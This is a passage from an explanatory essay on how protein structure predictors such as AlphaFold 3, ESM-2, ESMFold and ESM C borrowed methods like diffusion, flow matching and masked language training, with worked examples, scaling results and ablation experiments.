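They also settled whether the network should predict the noise, as Ho and colleagues preferred, or the clean data, by making the answer depend on the noise level. Their D adds a scaled copy of the noisy input to a scaled output of the network. At σ = 0.1 it keeps 96% of the input, so the network supplies only a small correction, which amounts to predicting the noise. At σ = 10 it keeps 0.25% of the input, so the network predicts nearly all of the clean data. The weight λ exactly cancels the scaling of the network's output,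 so errors in that output count equally at every noise level.

A trained D cannot turn pure noise into a finished result in one step, because minimizing squared error favors averages. Suppose an atom is equally likely to be at 0 Å or 8 Å. Guessing 0 gives a squared error of 0 half the time and 64 the other half, or 32 on average. Guessing 4 always gives 16, so the network learns to predict 4 Å, even though the atom is never there. For images at very high noise, the prediction with the lowest squared error on average is a blur close to the mean of the training set.

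Sampling avoids the blur by moving only part of the way towards each answer and then asking again. If *x* is the current noisy value and σ′ is the next, lower noise level, the simplest rule is

x′ = x + (σ′ − σ) × (x − D(x; σ))/σ

Take one coordinate of one atom, with σ = 10 Å and *x* = 14 Å, and suppose the network estimates the clean value as 4 Å. The slope is (14 − 4)/10 = 1. Lowering σ from 10 to 5 changes the coordinate by −5 × 1, so it moves to 9 Å. The network then looks at the new, less noisy structure and makes a new estimate. With invented estimates for the later steps, the whole calculation might go like this:

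| σ | Coordinate x | Estimate D | Slope (x − D)/σ | Next σ | New coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 | 4 | 1.0 | 5 | 9 |
| 5 | 9 | 3 | 1.2 | 2 | 5.4 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 0 | 3.2 |

The last step sets the coordinate to exactly the network's estimate. By then little noise is left, so the estimate is no longer an average of very different possibilities. All the other coordinates change at the same time, and the network takes them all as input, so the position of one atom affects the estimates for its neighbours. A real sampler takes more steps, and some samplers add a little fresh noise along the way. Starting from different noise can lead to a different result, such as 0 Å on one run and 8 Å on the next.

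### What AlphaFold 3 changed

In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) call their method "a relatively standard diffusion approach". Isomorphic Labs likewise describes the network as "akin to those found in AI image generators". Before AlphaFold 3, DiffDock had used diffusion in 2022 to fit small molecules into proteins, and RFdiffusion and Chroma had used it in 2023 to design new proteins. DeepMind could therefore draw on experience from structural biology as well as from image generation.

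| | AlphaFold 2 | AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment of related sequences | Updated in all 48 Evoformer blocks | Used in 4 simpler blocks, then dropped |
| Pair table | 48 blocks with triangle updates and triangle attention | 48 "pairformer" blocks, with largely the same operations |
| Placing the atoms | Structure module, with rigid triangles and side-chain angles | Diffusion module, with raw coordinates |
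| Rotations | Symmetry built into the structure module | Random rotations of the training examples |
| Chemical rules | Penalties for impossible geometry in training | No such penalties in the network's training; penalties when ranking finished predictions |

Unlike the Evoformer, AlphaFold 3 extracts information from the alignment early on, using a weighted average that takes little computation. It then keeps only the pair table and one list of numbers for each *token*, which is one building block of a protein, DNA or RNA chain, or a single atom of a small molecule. AlphaFold 3 kept the triangle operations, which DeepMind had invented for proteins, almost unchanged, so it replaced only some of the specialised components with ones from general-purpose research.

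The diffusion module replaces AlphaFold 2's structure module. It takes a cloud of noisy atom positions and the output of the pairformer, and estimates the true positions. In the architecture diagrams of Abramson and colleagues, it has three blocks of attention among nearby atoms, 24 among all the tokens, and another three among nearby atoms.

AlphaFold 2's structure module was *equivariant*, meaning its formulas guaranteed that rotating the input would rotate the prediction without otherwise changing it. Abramson and colleagues found that they didn't need this built-in symmetry and left it out of AlphaFold 3 to simplify the network. Instead, they randomly rotated and shifted each structure during training, so the network learned from examples that orientation does not matter.

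Experience with AlphaFold 2 encouraged the switch to diffusion. The developers had found that removing most of the structure module's complexity made its predictions only modestly less accurate. The specialised geometry therefore added little accuracy for proteins, and it made other molecules harder to model.

AlphaFold 2's structure module was hard to extend beyond proteins because it used rigid backbone triangles and side-chain angles that followed rules specific to the 20 amino acids. A drug molecule has no such backbone, and it may contain rings and branches that occur in no amino acid. DNA and RNA have backbones, but with different atoms and angles. To extend the module, DeepMind would have needed extra rules for each class of molecule, and the number of possible small molecules is practically unlimited. Raw coordinates describe the position of any atom with three numbers, whether it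 belongs to a protein, a strand of DNA or a drug.

Diffusion also replaced the carefully tuned penalties that AlphaFold 2 had needed to keep its structures chemically plausible. Such penalties would have been hard to write for arbitrary molecules. Learning to remove noise teaches the network to fit the large parts of a structure together when the noise is high, and to correct bond lengths and angles when the noise is low and the overall shape is already visible. Because each sample represents one possibility instead of an average of several, its bond geometry can be precise even where the atoms' positions are uncertain.

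AlphaFold 3's reduced reliance on the alignment also suits the wider range of molecules it handles. A synthetic drug has no evolutionary relatives to align, and an antibody and its target usually have no shared evolutionary history to indicate where they touch. Abramson and colleagues conclude that the lack of such evidence across molecules is not a major obstacle. AlphaFold 3 still predicts individual proteins less accurately when their alignments contain few sequences, much as its predecessor did.

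DeepMind had to change part of AlphaFold 2's training to use diffusion. AlphaFold 2 learned to estimate its own errors by comparing its finished structures with the true ones. A diffusion model is trained on single denoising steps, which don't produce a finished structure to compare, so DeepMind added a shortened sampling run of 20 steps to generate one. To save computation, DeepMind also ran the large pairformer once per example and then trained the diffusion module on 48 noisy versions of the same structure.

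### Accuracy against earlier tools

The most striking results were for *ligands*, small molecules, including most drugs, that bind to proteins. Abramson and colleagues tested predictions on PoseBusters, a benchmark of 428 protein–ligand structures, using a separate model trained on older data so that it could not have seen the answers. A prediction counted as a success if the root-mean-square distance between the ligand's predicted and true atom positions was less than 2 Å after the binding pockets were aligned.

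AlphaFold 3 beat AutoDock Vina, a standard program that searches for the best fit between a ligand and a protein, even though Vina was given the protein's measured structure and AlphaFold 3 only its sequence. It also beat RoseTTAFold All-Atom, another neural network that worked without the measured structure. If the methods were equally good, gaps this large would occur about 2 times in 10 trillion for Vina and far less often for RoseTTAFold All-Atom. With about 428 cases per method, those probabilities correspond to leads of roughly 20 to 25 percentage points over Vina and 30 to 35 over RoseTTAFold All-Atom, provided the success rates were not close to 0 or 100%.

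Results for other molecules were more varied:

| Task | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Proteins bound to DNA or RNA | RoseTTAFold2NA | More accurate, on 38 structures with DNA and 25 with RNA |
| RNA in the 2022 CASP contest | Best automated entry | More accurate on average, on about ten targets |
| RNA in the 2022 CASP contest | Best entry with human experts | Less accurate |
| Proteins bound to proteins | AlphaFold-Multimer 2.3 | More accurate, on 1,064 groups of similar interfaces |
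| Proteins bound to antibodies | AlphaFold-Multimer 2.3 | Markedly more accurate, on 65 groups, with 1,000 runs per target |
| Single proteins | AlphaFold-Multimer 2.3 | More accurate, on 338 groups |

AlphaFold-Multimer is the version of AlphaFold 2 that DeepMind trained for protein complexes. Comparing AlphaFold 3 with it does not isolate the effect of diffusion, because DeepMind also changed the alignment processing, the training data and the range of molecules. The evidence that diffusion helped with ligands is stronger, because predicting raw coordinates removed a specific obstacle. Even there, the results show only that diffusion was sufficient for high accuracy, and another method might also have achieved it.

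Abramson and colleagues believe that the right deep-learning framework can greatly reduce the amount of data needed for useful predictions. They expect future progress to come both from deep learning and from better laboratory techniques, which produce new structures to train on. If they are right, a narrow model without new deep-learning methods could still improve, but it would need more measurements for the same gain.

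### What diffusion made worse

Many proteins have disordered regions, stretches of the chain with no fixed shape. AlphaFold 2 usually drew these as long, loose ribbons, which biologists learned to recognise. A diffusion model produces sharp detail even when there is nothing definite to predict, and AlphaFold 3 tended to fill disordered regions with compact, plausible structures that do not exist. Abramson and colleagues call this hallucination, and for the term they cite a survey of language generators, which also invent plausible content.

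To address this, DeepMind added structures predicted by its older model, AlphaFold-Multimer, to AlphaFold 3's training data. Disordered regions appear in those structures as loose ribbons. This *cross-distillation* greatly reduced the problem. DeepMind also changed the ranking of finished predictions to favour those with more exposed surface, which loose ribbons have. The invented regions that remain usually have very low confidence scores, but they can lack the ribbon shape that used to make unreliable regions easy to spot.

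AlphaFold 3 inherited hallucination, a known weakness of diffusion models, and the correction came from AlphaFold 2, a specialised model without that weakness. General-purpose research did not have to solve hallucination first. However, the fix works by copying a model that already did not have the problem, so it would not have been available to a field that adopted diffusion without an equivalent of AlphaFold 2.

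Without training penalties for bad geometry, some chemical errors also remained. Many molecules exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, which can have very different effects in the body. AlphaFold 3 got the handedness wrong in 4.4% of its PoseBusters predictions, even though its input included the correct form and the ranking penalised mistakes. It also sometimes placed atoms on top of each other, and in a few cases entire protein chains overlapped. Penalties in the ranking made overlaps rarer, and nearly all that remained were in large complexes of protein with DNA or RNA.

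AlphaFold 3 can give different answers on different runs, but these do not reliably show how a protein moves. Cereblon, a protein that several cancer drugs target, is open when nothing is bound to it and closed when a drug is. AlphaFold 3 predicts the closed shape in both cases. Its samples reflect the static structures in the Protein Data Bank rather than the range of shapes that a molecule takes in solution. Abramson and colleagues also found that accuracy on antibodies kept rising with more runs of the whole model, up to 1,000. Drawing five diffusion samples per run instead of one made no significant difference, so little of the useful variety came from the diffusion step, which was borrowed from image generation.

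### Borrowing after AlphaFold 3

DeepMind published pseudocode with the AlphaFold 3 paper but not the code itself, and other groups built open versions, including Boltz, Chai, Protenix and OpenFold3. Boltz kept the main simplification in AlphaFold 3's diffusion module, which was to leave out built-in symmetry. *Flow Autoencoders Are Effective Protein Tokenizers* (Dilip, Zhang et al., 2025) lists both among the models that succeeded without it.

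Meanwhile protein researchers were adopting a newer relative of diffusion, *flow matching*, which machine-learning researchers introduced in 2022. It connects each random starting point x₀ to a real example x₁ by a path, usually a straight line:

xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁

Here *t* runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (clean data). The network takes xₜ and *t* as input and learns to predict the velocity, x₁ − x₀. If a coordinate starts at −6 Å and its true value is 4 Å, the velocity is 10 and the halfway point is −1 Å. To generate a structure, the computer starts from noise and repeatedly adds the predicted velocity multiplied by a small step in *t*. A step of 0.1 moves the coordinate from −1 Å to 0 Å. The true endpoint is unknown during generation, so the network predicts an average velocity over the possible endpoints and updates that prediction at each step, much as a diffusion model does.

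Dilip and colleagues, most of them at the California Institute of Technology, used flow matching to build Kanzi, a *tokenizer* for protein structures. Tokenizers are common in image generation, where they compress a picture into a short code that a second model can learn to generate. Kanzi gives each amino acid one of 1,000 symbols to describe the local structure, so that the kind of model used for text can process shapes as strings of symbols. A flow-matching network turns the symbols back into coordinates.

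Dilip and colleagues credit computer vision with the idea of using a diffusion model for this last step. They cite FlowMo and DiTo, two image tokenizers from 2025, and they adapted the approach to proteins that same year. By comparison, AlphaFold 3 came two years after the paper by Karras and colleagues.

Earlier protein tokenizers relied on AlphaFold 2's inventions, such as invariant point attention and the frame-aligned point error. Kanzi replaced these with ordinary attention and a single flow-matching error. It was competitive with the tokenizer of ESM3, a large protein model, though it was a twentieth of the size and used a four-hundredth of the training data. The image design needed changes because a protein backbone contains far fewer numbers than a picture. For example, the part that writes the symbols worked only after Dilip and colleagues merged two separate streams of data into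 one. A text-style model trained on Kanzi's symbols generated better new proteins than similar symbol-based models, but still fell short of the best diffusion models that work directly on coordinates.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took the same approach further in *Flow-Matching-Based Protein Structure Tokenizer Made Efficient and Easy*, and they too trace it to image research. They trained their model, ProFiT, on about 600,000 predicted structures, randomly rotated as for AlphaFold 3. Many of its 8,192 symbols fell out of use, and the decoder failed when a string contained even small mistakes. Zhang and colleagues therefore recycled the idle symbols and hid random parts of the strings in training so that the decoder learned to cope with errors. ProFiT then matched or nearly matched the best tokenizer on each of four sets of test structures.

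Other groups adopted flow matching but kept the specialised geometry. In *Flexibility-conditioned protein structure design with flow matching*, Viliuga, Seute and colleagues (2025) designed proteins whose parts move by chosen amounts, which matters for enzymes that open and close as they work. Their model, FliPS, represents amino acids as rigid triangles, as AlphaFold 2 did, and uses a form of attention derived from invariant point attention. Because a triangle's orientation can't change along a straight line, the flow-matching path has to follow the shortest rotation between two orientations. In simulations, the designed proteins moved roughly as intended.

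*ProHiFlo* (Wang, Cleti and Jano, 2026) also kept built-in symmetry, and generated protein backbones in 50 steps, compared with 200 for RFdiffusion. Protein designers thus still disagree about whether AlphaFold 2's geometry is worth its complexity, but both sides now use a generative method that came from general-purpose deep learning research.

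## Evidence from scaling experiments: protein language models and ESMFold

The AlphaFold papers record where each part of the system came from, but not how much a borrowed method improves when researchers enlarge the model. Researchers measure that with scaling experiments, in which they train one design at several sizes and test every version the same way. Protein language models suit these experiments well because their developers copied a training method for text almost unchanged, then enlarged the networks as text researchers had done.

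### The text recipe, with amino acids for words

Protein language models learn mainly through BERT's masked training, which AlphaFold 2 used only as a side task. Each amino acid is a token, like a word or part of a word in a text model. Training hides about 15% of the amino acids in each protein at random, and the network assigns a probability to each of the 20 amino acids at every hidden position. Developers then train a larger network the same way.

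Take the first sequence in the toy alignment, MGDASTKP, and hide the K in position 7. AlphaFold 2 would have the other three sequences for comparison, but a protein language model has only MGDAST_P, so it must have learned the link between positions 3 and 7 from other proteins. Suppose it gives these probabilities:

| Amino acid | K | R | D | P | The 16 others together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
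| Probability | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.24 |

R (arginine) is positively charged, like K, so it comes second. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, here −ln 0.50 = 0.69. If the hidden amino acid had been D, the loss would have been −ln 0.05 = 3.00. *Endowing protein language models with structural knowledge* gives the quantity that training minimises, averaged over many proteins, as

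loss = −Σᵢ ln p(xᵢ | visible amino acids)

where the sum runs over the hidden positions i, and xᵢ is the correct amino acid at each.

*Perplexity* is *e* raised to the power of the average loss. A perplexity of 5 means the network's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among five equally likely amino acids. If the two losses above came from two hidden positions, their average would be 1.84 and the perplexity about 6.3. A perfect model has a perplexity of 1, and one that guesses at random has 20.

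The case for enlarging the networks also came from work on text. A *scaling law* is a formula for how the loss falls as the model, the data or the computation grows. *A Comprehensive Review of Protein Language Models* (2025) traces these laws to OpenAI, which worked them out while developing its GPT models. Attention and diffusion came to protein research from projects on translation and images, but scaling laws came from a company building general-purpose AI systems. They help researchers decide how big a model to build, but they are not a component of the model.

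*RITA* (2022) reported a similar law for proteins, based on four models with up to 1.2 billion parameters (adjustable weights). These models generated proteins instead of filling in blanks. Their loss fell more steeply with size than it does for text, which suggested that increasing model size helps more for proteins. All but the smallest still seemed undertrained after 150 billion amino acids, about six times as many as the largest model should need according to the formulas for text. The 2025 review repeats this conclusion and calls for larger models. But the law describes only the loss, and biologists want to know structures and the effects of mutations.

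### Six sizes of ESM-2

Meta used its ESM series to test whether a lower loss leads to better predicted structures. ESM-1b had 650 million parameters, and its successor ESM-2 came in six sizes, from 8 million to 15 billion. Meta trained ESM-2 on UniRef, a public database that groups similar protein sequences so that near-copies do not dominate. The training data included roughly 65 million distinct sequences, sampled from about 43 million groups, and no measured structures.

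The project's software page, *fair esm*, lists the results. The contact column below uses the same percentage measure as the RaptorX-Contact results. The other two columns give scores from 0 to 100 for predicted structures, one for the 2020 CASP proteins and the other for proteins from CAMEO, a continuous test that uses newly released structures.

| Model | Parameters | Contacts | CASP14 structures | CAMEO structures |
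|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-1b | 650 million | 41.1 | 41.6 | 64.5 |
| ESM-2 | 8 million | 15.9 | 36.7 | 48.1 |
| ESM-2 | 35 million | 28.8 | 41.4 | 56.4 |
| ESM-2 | 150 million | 42.2 | 49.0 | 64.9 |
| ESM-2 | 650 million | 50.1 | 51.3 | 70.1 |
| ESM-2 | 3 billion | 52.7 | 52.5 | 71.8 |
| ESM-2 | 15 billion | 54.5 | 55.4 | 72.1 |

Larger models were better on all three tests, so filling in blanks teaches a network about protein shapes, and a larger network learns more. But most of the gain came at the smaller sizes. Going from 8 million to 650 million parameters added 34 points of contact precision, while a further 23-fold increase to 15 billion added 4.4 points, and only 2.0 on CAMEO.

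Among the larger models, better design mattered more than size. ESM-2 with 650 million parameters beat the equally large ESM-1b by 9 points at contact prediction, about twice the gain from enlarging ESM-2 23-fold to 15 billion parameters. Even the 150-million-parameter ESM-2 scored slightly higher than ESM-1b.

Alignments also remained valuable. GREMLIN, a statistical program that specialists built to find contacts in alignments, scored 39.3 on the same contact test, and ESM-2 overtook it without an alignment only at about 150 million parameters. The MSA Transformer, Meta's language model for alignments, scored 57.4, higher than the largest ESM-2 model.

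Perplexity also improved with size. NVIDIA's *ESM-2* page lists Meta's original figures as 6.95 for the 650-million-parameter model and 6.49 for the 3-billion-parameter model. On a new set of test proteins, NVIDIA measured 7.00 and 6.00. Changing the test proteins changed the larger model's perplexity by about as much as increasing model size did in Meta's figures, so perplexities from different test sets are a poor guide to which model is better.

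Every model in the ESM-2 series is a transformer trained to predict masked amino acids. The results show how the performance of that combination changes with model size, but not whether a different kind of network would have done as well.

### ESMFold: a language model in place of the alignment

AlphaFold 2 has to search large databases for a protein's relatives before it can predict the protein's structure. Meta's ESMFold skips this search and gets the evolutionary information from ESM-2, a protein language model. Bochtler explains that researchers working on language often feed the word representations from a large model's top layers into a smaller network trained for a single task, such as spam filtering. ESMFold applies the same approach to protein structure.

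ESM-2 converts a protein's sequence into a list of numbers for each amino acid that reflects the rest of the chain. These lists replace the alignment. They pass into a "folding trunk" of 48 blocks, which *Structural Modeling of Nanobodies* describes as a simplified version of AlphaFold 2's Evoformer, and then into a structure module like AlphaFold 2's, which places the atoms. Most of the system after the language model therefore still follows DeepMind's design.

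ESMFold also depended on AlphaFold 2 for training data. Meta trained it on measured structures from the Protein Data Bank and about 13 million structures that AlphaFold 2 had predicted with an average confidence above 70 out of 100. AlphaFold 2 used alignments to make those predictions, so ESMFold learned from alignments indirectly, even though it does not need them to predict a structure.

*Cutting-edge deep-learning based tools for metagenomic research* reports that ESMFold did well on benchmarks and was 10 to 100 times faster than AlphaFold 2, but less accurate. *AlphaFold2 in biomedical research* reports that ESMFold's accuracy drops on sequences where ESM-2 has a high perplexity, and that it is weaker than AlphaFold 2 on complexes of several chains. The first weakness follows from ESMFold's design, because it has no alignment to use instead if the language model has not learned what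 is typical of a protein's family.

The extra speed made it practical to predict structures for hundreds of millions of *metagenomic* proteins. Their sequences come from DNA that researchers collect in bulk from places like soil, seawater and the gut, usually without knowing which organisms it belongs to. In November 2022 Meta released an atlas of 617 million of these predicted structures, and in March 2023 it added 150 million more.

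### Mutation effects: larger models fall behind

Doctors want to know whether a mutation in a patient's gene damages the protein, and enzyme designers want to know which changes would improve an enzyme. In a *deep mutational scan*, a laboratory makes many variants of one protein and measures how well each works. *ProteinGym*, by Notin, Kollasch and colleagues, is a benchmark built from such experiments. It covers 217 scans with millions of variants, according to *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026).

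The models receive none of these measurements in the standard test. A researcher scores each mutation by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new amino acid's probability to the original's. In the worked example, replacing K with R scores ln(0.20/0.50) = −0.92, replacing it with D scores −2.30, and replacing it with P scores −3.91. The model therefore ranks R as the mildest change and P as the most harmful. The researcher then compares this ranking with the laboratory's using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the orders match exactly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

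On this test, the largest models are not the best. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction*, list three model families in which medium-sized versions outperform much larger ones:

| Model family | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 | 650 million | 3 billion and 15 billion |
| xTrimoPGLM | 3 billion | 10 billion and 100 billion |
| ProGen3 | 1 billion and 3 billion | 10 billion and 46 billion |

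arogozhnikov (2026) summarises an analysis in which Notin reached a similar conclusion: scores level off after about 1 billion parameters and decline after 5 billion. The leading methods combine alignments with three-dimensional structures, and even very simple combinations of the two beat language models with billions of parameters.

Other studies found that small models are often enough. Li et al. (2024), in *Feature Reuse and Scaling*, ran 370 experiments applying protein language models to other tasks. Training on sequences helped with almost all the tasks, but most relied on simple features that the models learned early, so further training did not improve the results. According to Valence Labs' *Tackling protein language model training*, a group at Genentech trained a model in one day that predicted mutation effects about as well as a 3-billion-parameter ESM model, which took more than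 15,000 times as many GPU hours to train.

Even the loss may improve less with scale than *RITA* suggested. In *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?*, Serrano, Ciudad and Molina (2024) looked for the best balance between model size and training data for a given amount of computation. They found diminishing returns from larger models and a plateau in the training loss. After a single pass through its training data, their 35-million-parameter model reached a perplexity comparable to those of the 15-billion-parameter ESM-2 and the 100-billion-parameter xTrimoPGLM. This suggests that much of the computation used to train the larger models was inefficient, though a similar perplexity does not mean the small model would predict structures as well.

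### Why a lower loss can give worse predictions

Hou and colleagues trace the problem to overconfidence. A larger model has a lower loss because it gives higher probabilities to the amino acids found in nature. Suppose a model gives the K in position 7 a probability of 0.999 and splits the remaining 0.001 evenly among the other 19 amino acids. Its loss there is almost zero, so it fills in the blank very well. But every mutation at that position gets the same score, about −9.9, so the scores don't distinguish harmless changes from fatal ones. A very weak model fails for the opposite reason. It gives all 20 amino acids similar probabilities, so every mutation scores near zero.

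PTEN, a heavily studied human protein that is mutated in many cancers, shows both failures. In laboratory scans, about 20% of its mutations are damaging, and most of the rest have little effect. The 8-million-parameter ESM-2 model scores nearly all mutations as harmless, and the 15-billion-parameter model scores most as very harmful. The 150-million-parameter model separates the two groups much as the experiments do. Its scores have a correlation of 0.55 with measured cell growth and 0.46 with protein stability, while the smallest and largest models stay below 0.3 on both.

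Across 154 scans, Hou and colleagues found that predictions were best when the model gave a protein's natural amino acids an average probability of about 0.3. All six sizes of ESM-2 did about equally well on proteins in that range. The 650-million-parameter model did best overall because more proteins fell in that range with it than with the other sizes.

Hou and colleagues found some evidence that large models could become too sure of protein families by memorising those that occur often in their training data. Proteins with more relatives in the training data tended to get higher probabilities. But the increase in probability from small to large models had no clear connection with how many relatives a protein had or how similar they were, and an excess of relatives did not explain why predictions got worse at high probabilities.

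Chance also affects the results. Hou and colleagues compared five copies of ESM-1v, an earlier model, that differed only in the random choices made during training. For about a tenth of the proteins, the average loss differed by more than 0.5 between copies. For one protein, Mafg, it was 1.1 in one copy and 2.3 in another, which correspond to probabilities of roughly 0.33 and 0.10 per amino acid. Differences that large affect the mutation scores but have nothing to do with biology.

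Others blame the data. *Protein Language Models*, the paper behind the AMPLIFY model, questions whether sequence databases accurately reflect which proteins work well. The databases contain proteins that evolution preserved and biologists happened to sequence, so a model can get better at predicting these sequences without getting better at predicting function.

*Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (2025) tested the effect of more data by training AMPLIFY models on yearly snapshots of a UniRef database from 2011 to 2024. It found no clear scaling law for predicting mutation effects, but also no sign that more data had stopped helping. The study's conference abstract, *Scaling and Saturation Protein Language Models with Biological Data*, describes biological data as redundant, noisy and sparse, and reports that predictions improved with added data, but not steadily.

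Some researchers think that the test, or the way it is applied, makes large models look worse than they are. Carlin questions whether ProteinGym is a good benchmark for judging scale, since larger language models trained on more data generally do better and scores on a good benchmark should reflect that. This reasoning is partly circular, because it assumes that protein models improve with scale as language models do, which is the point in dispute. *Reverse Distillation* (Catrina et al., 2026) offers stronger evidence. It separates the features that large and small ESM-2 models share from those that only the larger ones add, so that the two sets do not interfere. After this correction, the 15-billion-parameter model gave the best results on ProteinGym. The largest model had therefore learned useful information about mutations that the usual way of reading its output obscured.

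*No Generation without Representation* (2026) reports that another remedy is to retrieve related sequences when making a prediction, which restores the evolutionary comparison that ESMFold had dropped. Retrieval is the main way protein language models use extra computation to improve accuracy after training, whereas chatbots typically write out longer chains of reasoning.

### More varied sequences: ESM3, ESM C and ESMFold2

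Researchers tried to overcome the limits of ESM-2 in different ways with two newer models, ESM3 and ProGen3. ESM3 combines sequences with information about structure and function, and it can design proteins as well as analyse them. *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* describes its best-known design, a fluorescent protein that matches its closest known relative at only 58% of positions and still glows in the laboratory. Size may matter more for design than for scoring mutations. *Scaling Unlocks Broader Generation and Deeper Functional Understanding of Proteins* reports that scaling ProGen3 to 46 billion parameters and 1.5 trillion amino acids broadened the range of proteins it can generate, but the 1-billion-parameter version scores mutations better than the 46-billion one on ProteinGym.

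ESM C kept masked training but changed the training data. An earlier BioMap Research study of more than 300 models had found that masked models overfit when trained repeatedly on the same UniRef sequences, and that adding metagenomic sequences helped prevent this. Neurohive's *ESM Cambrian*, a summary of the ESM C paper, reports that ESM C used 56 times as much training data as ESM-2, up from about 50 million sequences to 2.8 billion. Most of the added sequences came from metagenomic samples.

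Biohub, a non-profit research organisation, trained ESM C at 300 million, 600 million and 6 billion parameters and released the models in May 2026. Biohub's *ESM Cambrian* reports that the 300-million model performs about as well as the 650-million ESM-2, and that the 600-million model rivals the 3-billion ESM-2. The 6-billion model beats every ESM-2 by a wide margin at predicting contacts.

Each tenfold increase in training compute adds about the same number of points, so each further point takes more compute than the last. Biohub describes these returns as "non-diminishing", which is true only when the gains are measured against the logarithm of compute. Even so, ESM C shows no plateau between 600 million and 6 billion parameters, where ESM-2's gains had slowed sharply. The most likely reason is more varied data, but Biohub also trained the models for longer and updated the architecture,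 so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data.

Parts of the architecture also came from text models. According to Biohub's model card, *ESMC*, ESM C uses *rotary embeddings*, which rotate each token's query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so the match between two amino acids reflects how far apart they are along the chain. ESM-2 already had rotary embeddings, but ESM C adds SwiGLU, a gated version of the small networks between the attention layers.

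To study what ESM C had learned, Biohub used a newer method from research on large language models. A *sparse autoencoder* breaks a network's internal numbers down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Neurohive reports that an AI agent examined 195,000 annotated proteins and wrote a description of each of 16,384 features. One feature responds to a part of enzymes called the nucleophilic elbow, and was active in 75 of 99 enzymes that have this part, across 25 different overall shapes. In this case a narrow model's developers used a general-purpose AI system directly, as well as methods from research on such systems. Both helped them interpret ESM C, which would predict proteins just as well without them.

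Biohub then built ESMFold2 on top of the 6-billion-parameter model. It left the language model unchanged and trained 48 new folding layers to process its output, followed by a diffusion model that places individual atoms. Like AlphaFold 3, ESMFold2 can handle DNA, RNA and small molecules as well as proteins.

Antibodies are a hard test for structure prediction because alignments contain little information about where they bind. On the FoldBench benchmark, ESMFold2 predicted 50% of antibody–target complexes acceptably from single sequences, and AlphaFold 3 predicted 47% with alignments. Each figure has a margin of about 2 points, so the two are nearly tied. With alignments added, ESMFold2 reached 53%. Drawing 1,000 samples and keeping the one with the highest confidence score raised its single-sequence accuracy from 49% to 65%, and a version with half as many folding layers also reached 65%.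 In this test, extra computation at prediction time helped more than a larger folding network did.

ESMFold2 combines a plain BERT-like language model with folding layers and a diffusion model, so the system as a whole is not plain. Latent Space's *ESM*, the page for a podcast interview with Biohub's head of science, Alex Rives, nevertheless presents the result as proof that plain BERT-like models with enough varied data can beat specialised ones like AlphaFold 3. ESMFold2 was also trained on structures predicted by AlphaFold, according to Biohub's *ESMFold2* model card. Latent Space acknowledges in a footnote that this makes the system indirectly dependent on alignments.

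Biohub (2026) used ESMFold2 to design small proteins to bind to five targets in cancer and immunology. In laboratory tests, between 36% and 88% of the designs bound, depending on the target. For designs based on antibodies, the range was 15% to 29%. Biohub also released an atlas of 1.1 billion predicted structures.

These results complicate the dependence argument. Masked training worked for proteins with almost no change, which supports the premise that narrow models advance by borrowing methods. Building ever-larger networks, the strategy closest to what a halt would restrict, has been less reliable. It improved structure prediction, helped by far more varied sequences, but medium-sized models remain better at standard mutation scoring. A limit on model size would therefore hinder protein scientists more in some tasks than in others. The better designs and broader data that helped most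 in the largest ESM models do not themselves require a larger model.

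## Evidence from ablation and replacement experiments: which parts structure predictors need

In an ablation experiment, researchers remove one part of a model, retrain it and measure how much accuracy it loses. In a replacement experiment, they replace the part, usually with something simpler.

These tests bear on the first premise of the dependence argument, that narrow models advanced by borrowing from general-purpose research. The premise is stronger if structure predictors get much worse without attention, masked training or other methods from translation and image research, and weaker if most of the accuracy comes from parts DeepMind made for proteins.

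Two scores recur in the results, both running from 0 to 100. The global distance test (GDT), used in CASP, measures how many amino acids a prediction places close to their true positions. According to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (2021), a GDT of 70 roughly means that the overall fold is right, 90 that the atomic details are right too, and more than 95 that the prediction is as accurate as an experimentally determined structure.

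The local distance difference test (lDDT) compares distances instead of positions. It takes atoms that are close together in the true structure and measures how many of the distances between them the prediction reproduces. If a prediction folds both halves of a protein correctly but joins them at the wrong angle, the GDT drops sharply while the lDDT hardly changes.

### The order of losses in AlphaFold 2

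Jumper and colleagues trained reduced versions of AlphaFold 2 and compared each with the average of three complete versions that differed only in their random starting values. They tested all the versions on 87 domains (parts of proteins that fold as a unit) from the 2020 CASP, and on 2,261 newer protein chains with little resemblance to any known structure. The table lists the changes roughly from the smallest loss of accuracy to the largest.

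| What DeepMind removed | Origin of the removed part |
|---|---|
| Templates (known structures of related proteins) | Structural biology |
| The side task of predicting distances | Earlier protein predictors |
| The raw alignment, with pair statistics in its place | Mixed: biological data, read by borrowed attention |
| Invariant point attention | Made for proteins |
| Masked training on the alignment | Language research |
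| Recycling | Image analysis |
| Triangle updates, pair biases and gates, with plain axial attention in their place | Mostly made for proteins |
| Training the Evoformer on errors in the finished structure | Common practice in deep learning |
| Invariant point attention and recycling together | Both |

The complete versions in this comparison learned from measured structures alone, without self-distillation.

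The list includes both borrowed and protein-specific parts, and neither kind dominates. The most damaging single change was to stop training the Evoformer on errors in the finished structure. Normally, end-to-end training uses errors in atom positions to adjust weights all the way back to the start of the network. In the reduced version, the Evoformer learned only from side tasks such as predicting distances, much as the 2018 AlphaFold's network did. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* calls end-to-end training "the glue that makes the entire approach work". It is a basic, general method that most deep learning already used, so its importance is little evidence of whether protein models need a steady supply of new ideas.

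Average accuracy can also hide how much a part matters for some proteins. AlQuraishi points out in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* that masked training helps moderately overall but is critical for proteins with only a few known relatives, where accuracy falls substantially without it. The benefit disappears when the alignment contains only one sequence, because there is nothing to compare it with.

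### Removing the borrowed parts

AlphaFold 2 still works without masked training or without recycling, though less well. None of the changes in the table removes all attention. The version without triangle updates used plain attention instead, and the version without invariant point attention still had attention throughout the Evoformer.

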